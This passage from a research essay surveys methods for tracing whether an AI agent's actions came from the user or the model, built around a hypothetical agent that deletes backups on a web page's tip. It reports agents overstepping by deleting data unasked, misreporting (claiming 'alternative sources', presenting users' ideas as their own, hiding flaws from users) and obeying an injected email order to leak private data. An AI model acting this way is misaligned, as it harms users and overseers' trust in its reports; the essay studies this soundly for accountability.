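The training labels were the hardest part, because nobody has a large collection of documents whose ideas have a known source. The researchers took a million web pages of at least 500 words that Pangram had labelled entirely human or entirely AI, and assumed that each page's ideas came from the same source as its prose. Some of these labels must be wrong, since a person may have written up a model's ideas. As a control, they trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the same pages and labels but gave it the full text, so any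 difference between the two detectors' results comes from using outlines instead of full text.

The table shows how often each detector's answer matched the source of the ideas, averaged over the evaluations in each row.

| Ideas | Prose | Evaluations | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 19 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| AI | AI | 19 | 91.1% | 98.9% | 97.3% |
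| Human | AI | 12 | 94.7% | 50.7% | 43.8% |
| AI | Human | 1 | 68.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

Pangram and ProseLens do badly in the last two rows because they detect who wrote the prose. IdeaLens is somewhat worse at recognising text that is AI throughout, but it is the only one of the three that mostly classifies text by who supplied the ideas when the ideas and prose come from different sources. Its false positive rate on fully human writing averaged 0.6%, and it flagged only one of about 10,000 web pages from 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

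IdeaLens also does much better than the earlier two-score method on HART. IdeaLens flagged about 91% of documents with AI content and 2.7% of those with human content, based on the rates Rajendhran and colleagues give for HART's English texts. The two methods weren't tested on exactly the same documents, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

The last row is based on only 50 stories. Seventeen computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote them in person, each from the outline of a GPT-5.6 Sol story that the writer had not read. IdeaLens flagged 34 of them, but with so few stories the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 79%. Twelve of the 16 it missed had fantasy or speculative elements, and the writers of the missed stories had generally added events or details of their own. IdeaLens also relied partly on names, since replacing the model's names for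 characters and places, such as Mara and Bellweather, with random ones lowered the average AI probability from 80% to 69%.

### How much of a plan a person has to supply

The most useful experiment for studying agents varied how much a person contributed while a model wrote every word. The researchers took 237 human-written documents and prepared six prompts for each, from a bare topic to a complete outline. GPT-5.6 models wrote a new document from each prompt. The middle column shows how many of the original's points appeared at least roughly in the new document.

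| What the prompt contained | Original points with a counterpart | Flagged by IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|
| Document type and topic | 30% | 94.9% |
| Also genre, audience and tone | 45% | 91.1% |
| Also the central theme | 83% | 86.1% |
| Also the order of the parts | 84% | 78.9% |
| Theme and full outline | 98% | 23.6% |
| Full outline, with an order to add nothing | 99% | 6.8% |

When an AI had written the source document, IdeaLens flagged at least 96% of the results at every level. The drop in the table therefore comes from the human content of the prompts, not from their length.

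A "human" label is informative here. IdeaLens gave it to 93.2% of documents that followed a complete human outline and 5.1% of those written from a topic alone, a likelihood ratio of about 18. An "AI" label is much weaker evidence about whether a person gave any direction. People who supplied the central theme as well as the topic shaped most of the document's points, at least roughly, but IdeaLens still labeled 86.1% of those documents "AI". A document written from a topic alone was only 1.1 times as likely to get that label.

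The op-ed shows how this can mislead. IdeaLens gave its ideas a 98.3% probability of being AI-generated, above the 86.3% threshold for a flag. Rajendhran and colleagues stress that this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller worked. The result would also fit if he had given a model the central argument and let it supply the supporting points.

Newer models weaken the method further. IdeaLens detected 97.0% of stories by five older models but only 62.8% of those by GPT-6 Astra and 51.2% of those by Claude Fable 5.1. Both newer models came out after the researchers collected IdeaLens's training data. Pangram still flagged at least 99% of the newer stories. If an agent runs on a model like Fable 5.1, a "human" label may be weak evidence that a person came up with the idea, because IdeaLens gives that label to nearly half of the stories that the model invented by itself. Retraining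 on newer models would probably help, but it would have to be repeated.

Extracting the outline adds some randomness, because Gemini may divide the same document differently each time. When the researchers extracted outlines five times, 94% of randomly chosen documents from other benchmarks kept the same label, but only 52.5% of documents near the threshold did.

### What makes an idea look like a model's

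To find out what IdeaLens relies on, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol compare the outline items that IdeaLens rated most human with those it rated most AI-like. This produced 79 features after merging. On 13,616 other items, 64 of the features pointed in the expected direction, one pointed the opposite way and 14 were unclear.

AI ideas often contain details that would fit almost anything. An AI review of a speaker praised its audio quality and low power use, while a human review of a camera noted that a tripod blocks the memory-card hatch. Some AI details look specific but have no practical use, such as advice that software teams adopt unspecified "risk reduction strategies".

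Overstated claims are another sign that an idea came from the model. One AI article predicted that a newly released Kia would leave a permanent legacy. AI ideas also tend to leave out drawbacks. An AI review of a MacBook described an ideal balance of power, battery life and build, whereas a human dog owner wrote about a practical limit, planning to stop at the first training certificate because the nearest suitable facility was 250 miles away.

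No single feature is strong evidence. An item that promised every benefit at once had a 27% chance of being rated more human than an item without that feature, and an item with a source the reader could look up had a 67% chance, where 50% would mean no connection. These figures measure agreement with IdeaLens, not with the known origin of each idea. The detector is accurate because a long document contains many items, so it can be much more reliable for a whole article than for one suggestion in it.

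Structure contributes little. Shuffling the items left the AUC at 0.993, while the roles without their content gave only 0.601.

### Recovering the instruction from the output

Prompt recovery, also called language model inversion, is the attempt to reconstruct a person's request from the text the model wrote.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to reconstruct a prompt from its answer, working backwards from the prompt's last token to its first. They had the target model generate text starting from each token in its vocabulary, reversed the sequences and trained the backward model to predict each previous token. They then trained it further on 400 real prompts and their answers. When the answers came from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, it exactly recovered 65% of 100 test prompts, which were only about 25 to 30 tokens long. The rate fell to 17% on answers from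 Llama 2 7B, which is from another model family.

In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) train an encoder to turn a model's answer into an internal representation from which the same model can write the prompt. This requires access to the model's weights. On Llama 2 7B, their method recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly, averaged over eight datasets. It recovered 0.4% of system prompts exactly, even with eight outputs from each. Longer prompts were generally harder to recover.

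Recovered prompts match the originals much better in meaning than in wording. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o, instead of human judges, compare the two. The average scores were 74 for user prompts and 94 for system prompts, against 8 and 28 for the average attempt to trick the model into revealing its prompt. Suhail and colleagues measured similarity of meaning, which was 84 out of 100 for Llama 2, nearly as high as the 86 for Qwen. But that measure is lenient, since a rival method in their comparison scored 65 even though it recovered fewer than 1% of prompts exactly and its output shared hardly any phrases with the originals.

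Accountability may depend on details that such scores don't capture. "Reduce our storage costs" and "reduce our storage costs by deleting old backups" are close in meaning, but only the second is an instruction to delete anything. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), which tests how much a research agent's web searches reveal about its task, uses a stricter scale from 1 to 5. Inferring only the company or topic scores 2, inferring fragments of the task scores 3, and a score of 4 requires inferring at least one of the agent's actual questions, with the right subject, measure and period.

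Some kinds of instruction are much harder to recover from an answer than others. *PRISM* (2026) recovers instructions from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The method recovered 77% of instructions with the full prompt in place, and 44% with the user's prompt removed and the answer unchanged. Without the prompt, it recovered 83% of benign requests, 32% of constraints on behaviour and 23% of hidden objectives. Someone with only the text would presumably recover less. An instruction such as "be bold, don't ask" is a constraint on behaviour, so it may be among the hardest to infer.

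As in the backup case, different requests can lead to the same output, which limits even the best recovery method. An investigator can test a recovered prompt by feeding it back into the model. When Suhail and colleagues did this, 62% of their recovered prompts reproduced the original answer exactly. A match shows that the prompt could have produced the answer, but not that anyone typed it.

### From essays and chat answers to agents

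These experiments mostly pair one prompt with one answer. An agent's report also depends on standing instructions, tool results, web pages and dozens of intermediate steps. Neither Suhail and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tried to recover a request from the final report of a long run. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) instead infers prompts from the sequence of websites an agent visits, but this requires a network log.

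Ideas that came from tools also pose a problem for IdeaLens, because it must label everything either human or AI. The features it treats as signs of human origin include checkable claims and details specific to one case. An agent that queries a billing system will fill its report with exact figures, even if nobody told it what to look for, so IdeaLens might attribute to a person an investigation that the model carried out alone. Results on peer reviews suggest that source material can matter. IdeaLens identified only 65% to 74% of AI reviews in three of the benchmarks, compared with 91% of AI documents overall, perhaps because the paper under review supplies many of the specifics.

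A person may have chosen or thought of an idea that is typical of a model. Like the peer reviewer who adopts a model's criticism, a manager may adopt a model's suggestion, and a detector that correctly traced it to the model would miss her decision. She might also have thought of it herself, since models learned many of their stock suggestions from people. For example, the advice to delete old backups to save money could come from an engineer, a web page or a model.

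Short requests cause the opposite error. A person who types "delete the old backups" has made the decision, but the model may choose every point in a long report about the deletion. The report's ideas could then look almost entirely like the model's, as in the experiment with prompts of increasing detail.

### The deleted backups, with only the final report

Suppose an investigator has only the agent's closing report, which describes a 22.5% saving from "switching off idle servers and cleaning up unused storage". IdeaLens would not help with a text this short. Its training documents had at least 500 words, and none of its eight formats is a report on a technical task.

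Given a longer report, IdeaLens would judge who decided what the report should say, not who decided on the actions it describes. Calling the permanent loss of backups "cleaning up" omits a serious drawback, and such omissions are one sign of an AI idea. This would be slight evidence that the model planned the report, but the model could have played down the deletion just as easily if the user had ordered it.

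Prompt recovery would probably get the topic right, since the report is about cloud costs. It might produce "cut our cloud costs by 20%", "switch off idle servers and clear out old storage", or "delete backups older than 90 days and tell me what we save". Any of these could have led to this report, but they differ in whether the user asked for the deletion. The report doesn't contain the 20% target, so even if prompt recovery produced the correct request, that request would be partly a guess.

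The vague phrase "cleaning up unused storage" may still be weak evidence that nobody ordered the deletion. An agent told to delete backups would probably mention them, because they were the point of the request. Suppose agents with such an order use the phrase in 20% of runs, and agents that delete backups without an order use it in 40%. The likelihood ratio is then 2 in favour of no order. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability that nobody ordered the deletion rises to 67%. These rates are invented, and an investigator who has only the report cannot estimate the real ones.

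## Can the transcript show whose idea each step was?

With the full transcript, an investigator no longer has to guess what the user typed. The simplest test is to search the transcript for the first mention of whatever is in dispute. In the backup case, this search finds the billing tool's reply and the web page, and two investigators would reach the same result within a minute.

A search works less well when an idea is reworded or develops over several messages. Suppose a user asks for a report, reads the model's ten-page draft and replies, "Keep it to one page." The user introduced the limit, but only because of the model's draft. Researchers now use language models to trace where such ideas came from across a whole dialogue. The results are good enough for comparing large groups of dialogues but less reliable for judging one disputed step, because they depend on what the judging model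 counts as a requirement and on whether the agent announced the step.

### How CoTrace traces a requirement

CoTrace, the scoring method that Kim and colleagues developed, treats a goal as a desired outcome together with the requirements it has to meet:

g = (o, R), where R = {r₁, r₂, …, rₖ}

The outcome o might be a one-day itinerary for Manhattan, and one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. A requirement must be a condition that a reviewer could mark as met or not met, and that someone stated or adopted in the dialogue. CoTrace doesn't infer wishes that nobody expressed.

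The analysis has four stages. GPT-5.1-mini and GPT-5.2 make the judgments.

1. A model splits every message into actions, the smallest things a speaker does in it, such as asking a question, setting a limit or supplying code. Each action gets a role. A "shaper" action proposes or changes a goal or requirement, an "executor" action carries one out, and anything else is "other".
2. A model lists the requirements for each outcome and notes which actions created, revised or deleted them.
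3. A program finds earlier messages that resemble the one in which the requirement arose. It converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning and keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.5. A model then judges how each action in these messages influenced the requirement. The influence is direct if the action explicitly creates or changes the requirement, and indirect if it only supplies context that leads to it. The model also judges later actions that carry the requirement out.
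4. The judgments become scores. Indirect influence or partial progress scores 1 to 3, and direct influence or full execution scores 4 or 5. Actions in the message that created the requirement get the full 5.

A speaker's contribution to one requirement is the sum of these scores:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r), over all actions a that speaker p performed in role ρ

Here I is the influence score of a single action, r is the requirement and ρ is the role (shaper or executor). Summing M over all requirements gives each speaker's total for that role. The program can then calculate shares from these totals.

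### Scoring the deleted backups

The table applies the formula to the backup case, with illustrative scores. The user's request creates the 20% target (5 points) and indirectly leads to both measures in the agent's plan (2 points each). The plan creates the two measures (5 points each). Switching off the servers and deleting the backups each carry out one measure in full (5 points) and make partial progress towards the target (3 points).

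| Requirement | User, shaping | Model, shaping | Model, executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut cloud costs by 20% | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch off the idle servers | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Delete backups older than 90 days | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 16 |

The model did all of the executing and 53% of the shaping. For the deletion alone, it did 71% of the shaping. That figure seems about right, since the user set a target that required something like the deletion but never asked for the deletion itself.

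However, the result depends on counting the deletion as a requirement. CoTrace instructs the judging model to leave out "implementation methods" and "one-off decisions", and either phrase could describe deleting some old backups. A judge that applied the rule strictly would drop the last two requirements and keep only the 20% target. The user would then be credited with 100% of the shaping. Both readings are reasonable, so the answer to the investigator's question depends on which one the judge uses.

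The instructions also exclude soft preferences, phrased with words such as "ideally" or "try to". If the user had added "ideally, keep anything we might need later", CoTrace would probably leave it out, although most people would consider it very important in deciding who was at fault.

The totals can mislead too. If the user had also specified ten details of the closing report's layout, at 5 points each, the model's share of the shaping would have fallen from 53% to 14%, even though the decision to delete the backups would still have come from the same place. The row for the disputed requirement is much more useful than the total for deciding who is to blame.

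CoTrace has only two speakers, the user and the assistant, so it can't credit anything to the operator, the billing tool or the web page. The tip about backups would either go uncounted or be credited to the model. General permissions such as "be bold, don't ask" can affect every step of a run without resembling any of them. An investigator could add the standing instructions to the dialogue as a human message, but the similarity filter would probably discard that line before it reached the judge, because it has nothing to do with servers or storage.

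### Who introduced the requirements

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 dialogues from ShareChat, a public collection of conversations with commercial chatbots. The dialogues covered programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Across the four kinds of task, people made 75–89% of the shaping contributions and models made 96–99% of the executing ones.

The models rarely set the overall outcome, but they contributed more to shaping sub-goals and most to shaping individual requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Many of these were technical constraints, assumptions about the computing environment or checks for correctness, which users seldom specify. The deletion in the backup case was at this level of detail, where a figure like "people did 80% of the shaping" is least informative.

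Requirements that people typed also had mixed origins. One of the researchers sorted 30 user-created requirements by how the model had influenced them, and 60% were reactions to something the model had supplied, such as a draft, some background or a plan. In the most common pattern among 30 model-created requirements (47%), the user had given a broad goal or hinted at a preference and the model had made it specific.

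Agents introduced a much smaller share of requirements than chatbots did. The figures were 5% for agents and 33% for chatbots in academic writing, 6% and 47% in data analysis, and 18% and 38% in planning. This is surprising, because agents have more freedom to act. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals.

Their own follow-up experiment suggests another explanation. They had models work with simulated users in two settings that differed only in whether the agent had to message the user before each tool call. The agents contributed directly to 42.9% of requirements when they had to send a message first and 24.5% when they didn't. When messages were optional, the agents mostly wrote to the user afterwards to report what they had done.

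Having to write a message may well lead a model to propose more. But CoTrace extracts requirements only from what the participants put into words, so an agent that acts on a choice without stating it may leave nothing to extract. If the agent in the backup case had skipped the plan at step 5 and just run the commands, the deletion might not have appeared in the table. An agent can therefore score low because it took little initiative or because it took initiative without announcing it. An investigator would need to check the tool calls to find out which.

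When the simulated users gave only short, vague hints about what they wanted, the models' share of requirements rose from 31% to 70%. In one case the simulated user remarked that two navigation problems "might be relevant" to a literature review. The model then set requirements including that the section be one flowing narrative without subheadings. The effect was smaller for agents that could act silently (18 percentage points) than for those that had to speak first (32 points).

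The models also carried out 35% of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them. The user would have learned of these requirements only when the work was finished, so continuing without complaint would not mean the user had approved them in advance.

The real dialogues come mostly from an older generation of models. The models identified in ShareChat's logs include GPT-4, GPT-4o and versions of Gemini up to 2.5 Pro. The agents ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents in late 2026 carry out far longer tasks between instructions, which leaves them more details to decide. The shares of 75–89% are therefore not reliable estimates for current agents.

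### How reliable the labels are

One of the researchers checked a sample of CoTrace's output from 37 dialogues by hand and accepted 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. These figures give the share of extracted items that were correct. They don't show how many requirements CoTrace missed, and the missed ones may matter more in an investigation. An analysis of the backup case that left out the deletion could still score 100% on this measure.

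The errors also followed a pattern. Six of the nine wrong influence labels credited the wrong party. In some of these cases, the user stated a broad goal, the model derived a concrete requirement from it, and the judge gave the main credit to the user. A request for a 20% cut that ends in deleted backups is the same kind of case, so CoTrace may be least reliable in the cases where people most want an answer.

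Kim and colleagues tested how much such errors affect their findings by deliberately corrupting the labels. Even with an error rate of 30%, the models' overall share of the shaping changed by only 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the averages are reliable, because random errors largely cancel out across hundreds of dialogues, but in a single run one wrong label can still attribute the deletion to the user instead of the model.

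The results also depend on which model acts as judge. The researchers compared GPT-5.2 with other models on which actions belonged to each requirement. Average overlap with GPT-5.2 was 70% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 28% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Llama 3.1 8B traced 77% of requirements to the assistant's messages, against 37% for GPT-5.2. The stronger judges agreed fairly well with GPT-5.2 on which dialogues had more human shaping and which had less (a rank correlation of 0.84 for Claude and 0.82 for a larger Llama model). CoTrace can support a claim that one user gave more direction than another, but the exact percentages depend partly on the judge.

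Seeing CoTrace's analysis changed people's views of who did the work more clearly than their views of whose ideas it followed. Ten people each planned a trip with a model, rated who had contributed what on a five-point scale, and rated it again after seeing the analysis. Their ratings of their own share of the execution fell by 1.8 points on average. Their ratings of their own part in shaping the goals moved by 1.0 point on average, but in both directions, so the mean rose by only 0.2. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that seeing CoTrace's scores may have pulled the second ratings towards those scores.

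One participant, who had used the model's suggestions as a starting point and chosen which to keep, objected that CoTrace gave no credit for the thought behind those choices. The complaint has some force, since choosing an idea can make a person answerable for it, as when a peer reviewer adopts a model's criticism.

People can agree on what a transcript shows and still disagree about what to do with it. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used CoTrace to review the same two students' chat logs and described the students' use of AI in broadly similar terms. One then lowered a student's mark from 100 to 0, and the other left it at 100.

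### Ratings of who led the work

Tracing every requirement takes many model calls, so large studies usually use a model to make a simpler judgment about each conversation or task. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, over two weeks in April and May 2026. A model placed each conversation on the Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1 (the AI acts alone) to H5 (the human has complete control). It rated 72% H4, "human leads, AI assists", and 18.2% H1 or H2, with little or no human involvement. The share at H1 or H2 varied widely by task, with 58.7% for making slide presentations and 4.9% for personal medical guidance.

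The same study found that most users gave vague, high-level instructions. In 41% of conversations, the user asked for everything at once, which received the lowest score for breaking a task into parts. A conversation can evidently be labeled "human leads" even when the user leaves most of the details to the model.

Shao and colleagues excluded Anthropic's agent products, so their figures provide little evidence about agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to Claude or the user. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When Claude made over 80%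 of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution.

These numbers fit CoTrace's picture of people setting the direction and models filling in the details. The study also shares one of CoTrace's difficulties, since deleting the backups could count as planning (choosing an approach) or execution (choosing a command). It left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Model initiative is probably most common in those sessions.

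The best-known rating of this kind concerns Anthropic's own research. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of measures meant to show the public how far AI is building its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

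*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its own research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model then graded the automation on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, an AI does most of a task from high-level prompts and people only supervise. None of the work reached full autonomy, but more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above. Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February.

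People mean different things by "lead", which such ratings don't account for. In the backup case, the user typed one request and took no further part, so the Human Agency Scale would presumably put the run at H1 or H2. The agent worked from a high-level prompt, which suggests AL4 on the scale Anthropic used. CoTrace, strictly applied, would credit the user with all of the goal-shaping. These results are compatible because the first two mostly reflect how much the person did during the task, while the third reflects who stated the task's aims. But a newspaper reader or a court could easily take any one of them as showing who was in charge.

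They also assume that all decisions are equally important. If the user made nine formatting choices and the agent made one choice to delete data, the session would count as 90% human-directed.

The figure of 72% also assumes that the model doing the rating is accurate. Shao and colleagues tested each of their rating prompts on ten conversations that they had labelled by hand. The model agreed with them 56% of the time at first, and they revised the prompts until it agreed on all ten. Even if the model had made no mistakes on ten new conversations, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, and these ten had already guided the revisions. The sample of about 250,000 conversations doesn't make up for this, because it only limits chance variation, to about 0.2 percentage points either way. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the rater. Better checks are hard to arrange for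 agents. Anthropic notes that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

In the 26% estimate, Claude models both gathered the evidence and graded it. A second copy of a model is likely to share the first one's blind spots, so it is a weaker check than a person or a rival company's model. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the result. February's share was under 1%, so if the same method produced it, the grader is very unlikely to have often chosen "leads" when people had really led. The boundary between collaborating and leading is a bigger worry. By August far more work was close to that boundary, and a slightly generous grader could have counted much of it as leading. The rapid rise is therefore more believable than the exact number.

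Another approach is to ask the people involved. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI model of the same name, analyses 769 task records from 56 participants and distinguishes who proposed each option from who selected it. For methods and parameters, the most common pattern was that the AI proposed and a human selected, at 55.4% of decisions. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of all decisions about methods and parameters, and the AI in 9.2%. For goals and scope, humans made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions.

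Separating the proposal from the selection solves the problem that CoTrace's dissatisfied participant raised. It would also help in the backup case, where the web page proposed the deletion, the model selected it and no human did either. But people can report only the decisions they noticed. *Atria Dawn* also mentions that many researchers ran their agents in modes that skip permission requests, and that within four weeks the median participant's agents went from 11.0 actions per human prompt to 28.5. Nobody can have considered many of the small choices, so the participants' answers would leave them out. The participants may also have preferred to think of themselves as the ones deciding.

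### Asking the agent where an idea came from

Agents often comment on the source of an idea as they work, with phrases such as "I thought" or "the user suggested". *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these comments are often unreliable, so an investigator can't depend on them alone to attribute steps.

Their study is mainly about bad advice. Programmers use the term "XY problem" for when a person asks for help with an attempted solution instead of describing the real problem. The researchers planted misleading suggestions in several kinds of task to see whether agents would follow them. To test attribution, they used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check whether a fix works.

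For each bug, a Gemini model with access to the code and the correct fix wrote a plausible but wrong diagnosis that began with "I think" and sounded confident. The researchers removed any suggestions from the original bug report and added the wrong diagnosis. The agent could ignore it and still solve the task, but success rates fell in all five models tested, by between 9% and 21% of their original level, so the suggestions steered some of the work.

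A judging model then examined the agents' reasoning in two stages. In the first, it received only the reasoning and copied out every statement about whose idea something was, leaving out routine remarks like "I will run the tests". It sorted the copied statements into first-person claims, such as "My initial idea", and third-person ones, such as "The user suggested". In the second stage, it received the planted suggestion and marked the statements that referred to that suggestion. Because the judge didn't have the suggestion during the first stage, it couldn't choose quotations to match it.

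An agent might also arrive at the same wrong idea unaided, or use the same technical terms for another reason, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the same tasks without the planted suggestion. In both models examined, agents presented the idea as their own more than twice as often with the suggestion as without it.

One of the bugs was in Django, a framework for building websites. According to the planted message, the login forms were failing to clean up usernames, and changing a particular function would fix the bug. The agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem", and said its first idea had been to change that same function. Anyone who read only that sentence would conclude that the model had come up with the diagnosis itself.

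If the control runs show how often agents would have had the idea anyway, the doubling implies that more than half of the first-person claims in the other runs exist because of the user's message. For an investigator who can see the agent's reasoning but not the user's message, "I thought" is in this setting evidence that the user suggested the idea, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 2 or more. This applies to confident, wrong suggestions about code. The ratio could differ for correct suggestions, or for ones an agent would often think of by itself.

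"I thought" is not always a false claim, though. A mechanic who accepts a customer's diagnosis might later say "I thought it was the battery" without meaning to take credit for the idea. Wu and colleagues also looked only at remarks that agents made in passing. They did not ask the agents who had proposed the fix, and an agent that still had the user's message in its context might well have answered correctly. The experiment shows that such phrases are poor evidence of whose idea something was, but it doesn't measure how often agents would answer a direct question wrongly.

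An agent's messages to the user can also differ from its reasoning. In an average of 92% of runs on a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the user's suggestion was flawed or against a policy. In 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on the model, the agent never told the user. From the messages alone, it would look as if the agent had seen nothing wrong. An investigator should ask for the reasoning as well as the messages, where the system has kept it.

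Unless it kept notes, an agent questioned after a run has no information about the run beyond the transcript it is given, so its answer is just another reading of the record, which a different model could also provide. If the system has discarded the original reasoning, the agent can only guess at it. It also cannot safely rely on the sender labels, because some systems let an operator insert text into the model's side of a conversation, and the operator's words may then appear in the record as the model's own.

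Suppose the finance worker asks the agent in the backup case why it deleted the files, and it replies, "I identified old backups as an opportunity to save money." The transcript partly supports this, since the model ran the searches and chose the measure. But it also shows that the suggestion came from a web page, which the agent's answer leaves out. The reply "You asked me to reduce costs" would have been true of the goal but misleading about the deletion. Either answer is worth checking against the earlier steps, but only a rerun without the page could show whether the agent would have deleted the backups anyway.

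## Would the agent have done the same without the instruction?

In the backup case, an investigator could run a counterfactual test by removing the line "be bold, don't ask" or the web page with the tip about old backups, then running the agent again to see whether it still deletes the files. Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test when they left out the planted suggestion in their control runs. Psychologists used the same logic in the much older dispute over who was really writing in facilitated communication.

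The test can give a clear answer when one instruction has a large effect and the original model and tools are still available. Small effects take hundreds of runs to detect, and instructions that work together can hide each other's influence. Even a clear answer only establishes whether the instruction caused the action, and an instruction can cause an agent to do something that nobody asked for.

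### Comparing two sets of runs

A single rerun proves little, because the same agent may delete the backups in one run and keep them in the next. The investigator therefore needs many runs of each kind:

effect of an instruction = P(action with the instruction) − P(action without it)

In an invented example, the agent deletes the backups in 41 of 50 runs with "be bold, don't ask" in its standing instructions and in 6 of 50 runs without it. The estimated effect is 82% − 12%, or 70 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/50 + 0.12 × 0.88/50), about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 56 to 84 points. With only ten runs of each kind and similar rates, the margin of error would be about 31 points. The original run should not count towards the 50, because the investigator chose it because it ended in a deletion.

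The 70-point difference describes what this agent tends to do, but an employer or a court will want to know whether the line caused the deletion in one particular run. The same counts partly answer that. Out of every 100 runs with the line, 82 end in deletion, and at most 12 of those would have ended that way without it. The line therefore caused the deletion in at least 70 of the 82, or 85%.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to test this for a particular run. If the software saved the random numbers that the model used to pick each token, it can replay the run with an edited instruction and the same numbers. Few operators are likely to have saved them, and the method also has to estimate any randomness in the agent's environment.

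### Tracing an action to events and sentences

A long run contains too many possible influences to test each one with 50 reruns. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks them without rerunning the agent, using the probability that the model assigns to the action it took.

In the first stage, the model rereads the recorded events one at a time. After each event, the method computes the log-probability of the action, and the event's score is the increase:

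gᵢ = log p(action | events 1 to i) − log p(action | events 1 to i − 1)

The table shows how this might look for the deletion command, again with invented numbers.

| Event just added | Log-probability of the command | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | −30 | – |
| User's request | −27 | 3 |
| Billing figures | −21 | 6 |
| Web page | −14 | 7 |
| Agent's own plan | −2 | 12 |

The plan has the largest gain because it states the deletion, but the idea came from earlier. Similarly, in one of the researchers' own cases, the top-ranked event behind a fitness coach's cautious advice was the agent's earlier reply about the user's knee injury, rather than the user's report of it. Gain also depends on the order of events. The standing instructions have none because nothing comes before them, and "don't ask" may only have an effect once the agent has found something worth asking about.

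The second stage scores each sentence s within the high-ranking events. "Drop" measures how much the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is missing, and "Hold" measures how well the sentence supports the action by itself:

Drop(s) = log p(action | context) − log p(action | context without s)

Hold(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | context)

The score is the sum of the two. The full-context term cancels out, leaving log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | context without s). A sentence therefore scores highly if the action is likely given that sentence alone and unlikely given the rest of the context. "Be bold, don't ask" would probably score low even if it mattered a lot, because it doesn't mention backups.

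Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs by Llama 3.1 70B, seven of which they designed. In one, an email contained a hidden order to send private data to a stranger. The agent obeyed, and the method gave the hidden order the highest score. In another, the agent failed to find a report, said it had used "alternative sources" and wrote a training manual anyway. The method traced the manual mostly to details in the user's request.

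Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those all five chose. The method's top sentence was one of these 94% of the time, against 81% for two rival methods. Those percentages match 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the gap may be only two cases. The comparison also measures agreement with human guesses about causes. The researchers did not remove the top sentences and rerun the agent to see whether it acted differently.

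### Cheaper substitutes for full reruns

Other methods also rescore the recorded action to save money. Leave-one-out removes one piece of text at a time and recomputes the action's probability. *ContextCite* (2024) removes many random combinations of pieces and fits a linear model to the results. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by reusing earlier computations, substituting smaller models and testing groups of sentences before individual ones.

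All of these methods lose information about what the agent would have done instead. Without "don't ask", it might have moved the backups to cheaper storage, or deleted them with a slightly different command. Either would lower the probability of the original command, but only the first would have saved the data.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) usefully refines the question by specifying which aspect of an action needs explaining. When an airline agent cancels a booking, the decision to cancel may rest on company policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's first message. In the backup case, the 90-day cut-off came from the web page, and the operator gave the agent freedom to act without approval.

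The system uses three small models as stand-ins for the agent's own model and a larger model to settle disagreements. It found the right source for 64.5% of test questions, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model, so it was still wrong more than a third of the time. The answers counted as correct came from human-checked readings of the transcript, not from rerunning the agent.

Another shortcut is to repeat only one decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends keeping the earlier steps fixed, because later steps in a full rerun may diverge for unrelated reasons. Runs can diverge quickly. When *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) blocked a web agent's original first action, the new run's next action matched the old one only 28% of the time. But repeating one decision misses any influence the instruction had on earlier steps. If the investigator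 removes "don't ask" just before the deletion, the agent has already planned to delete the backups.

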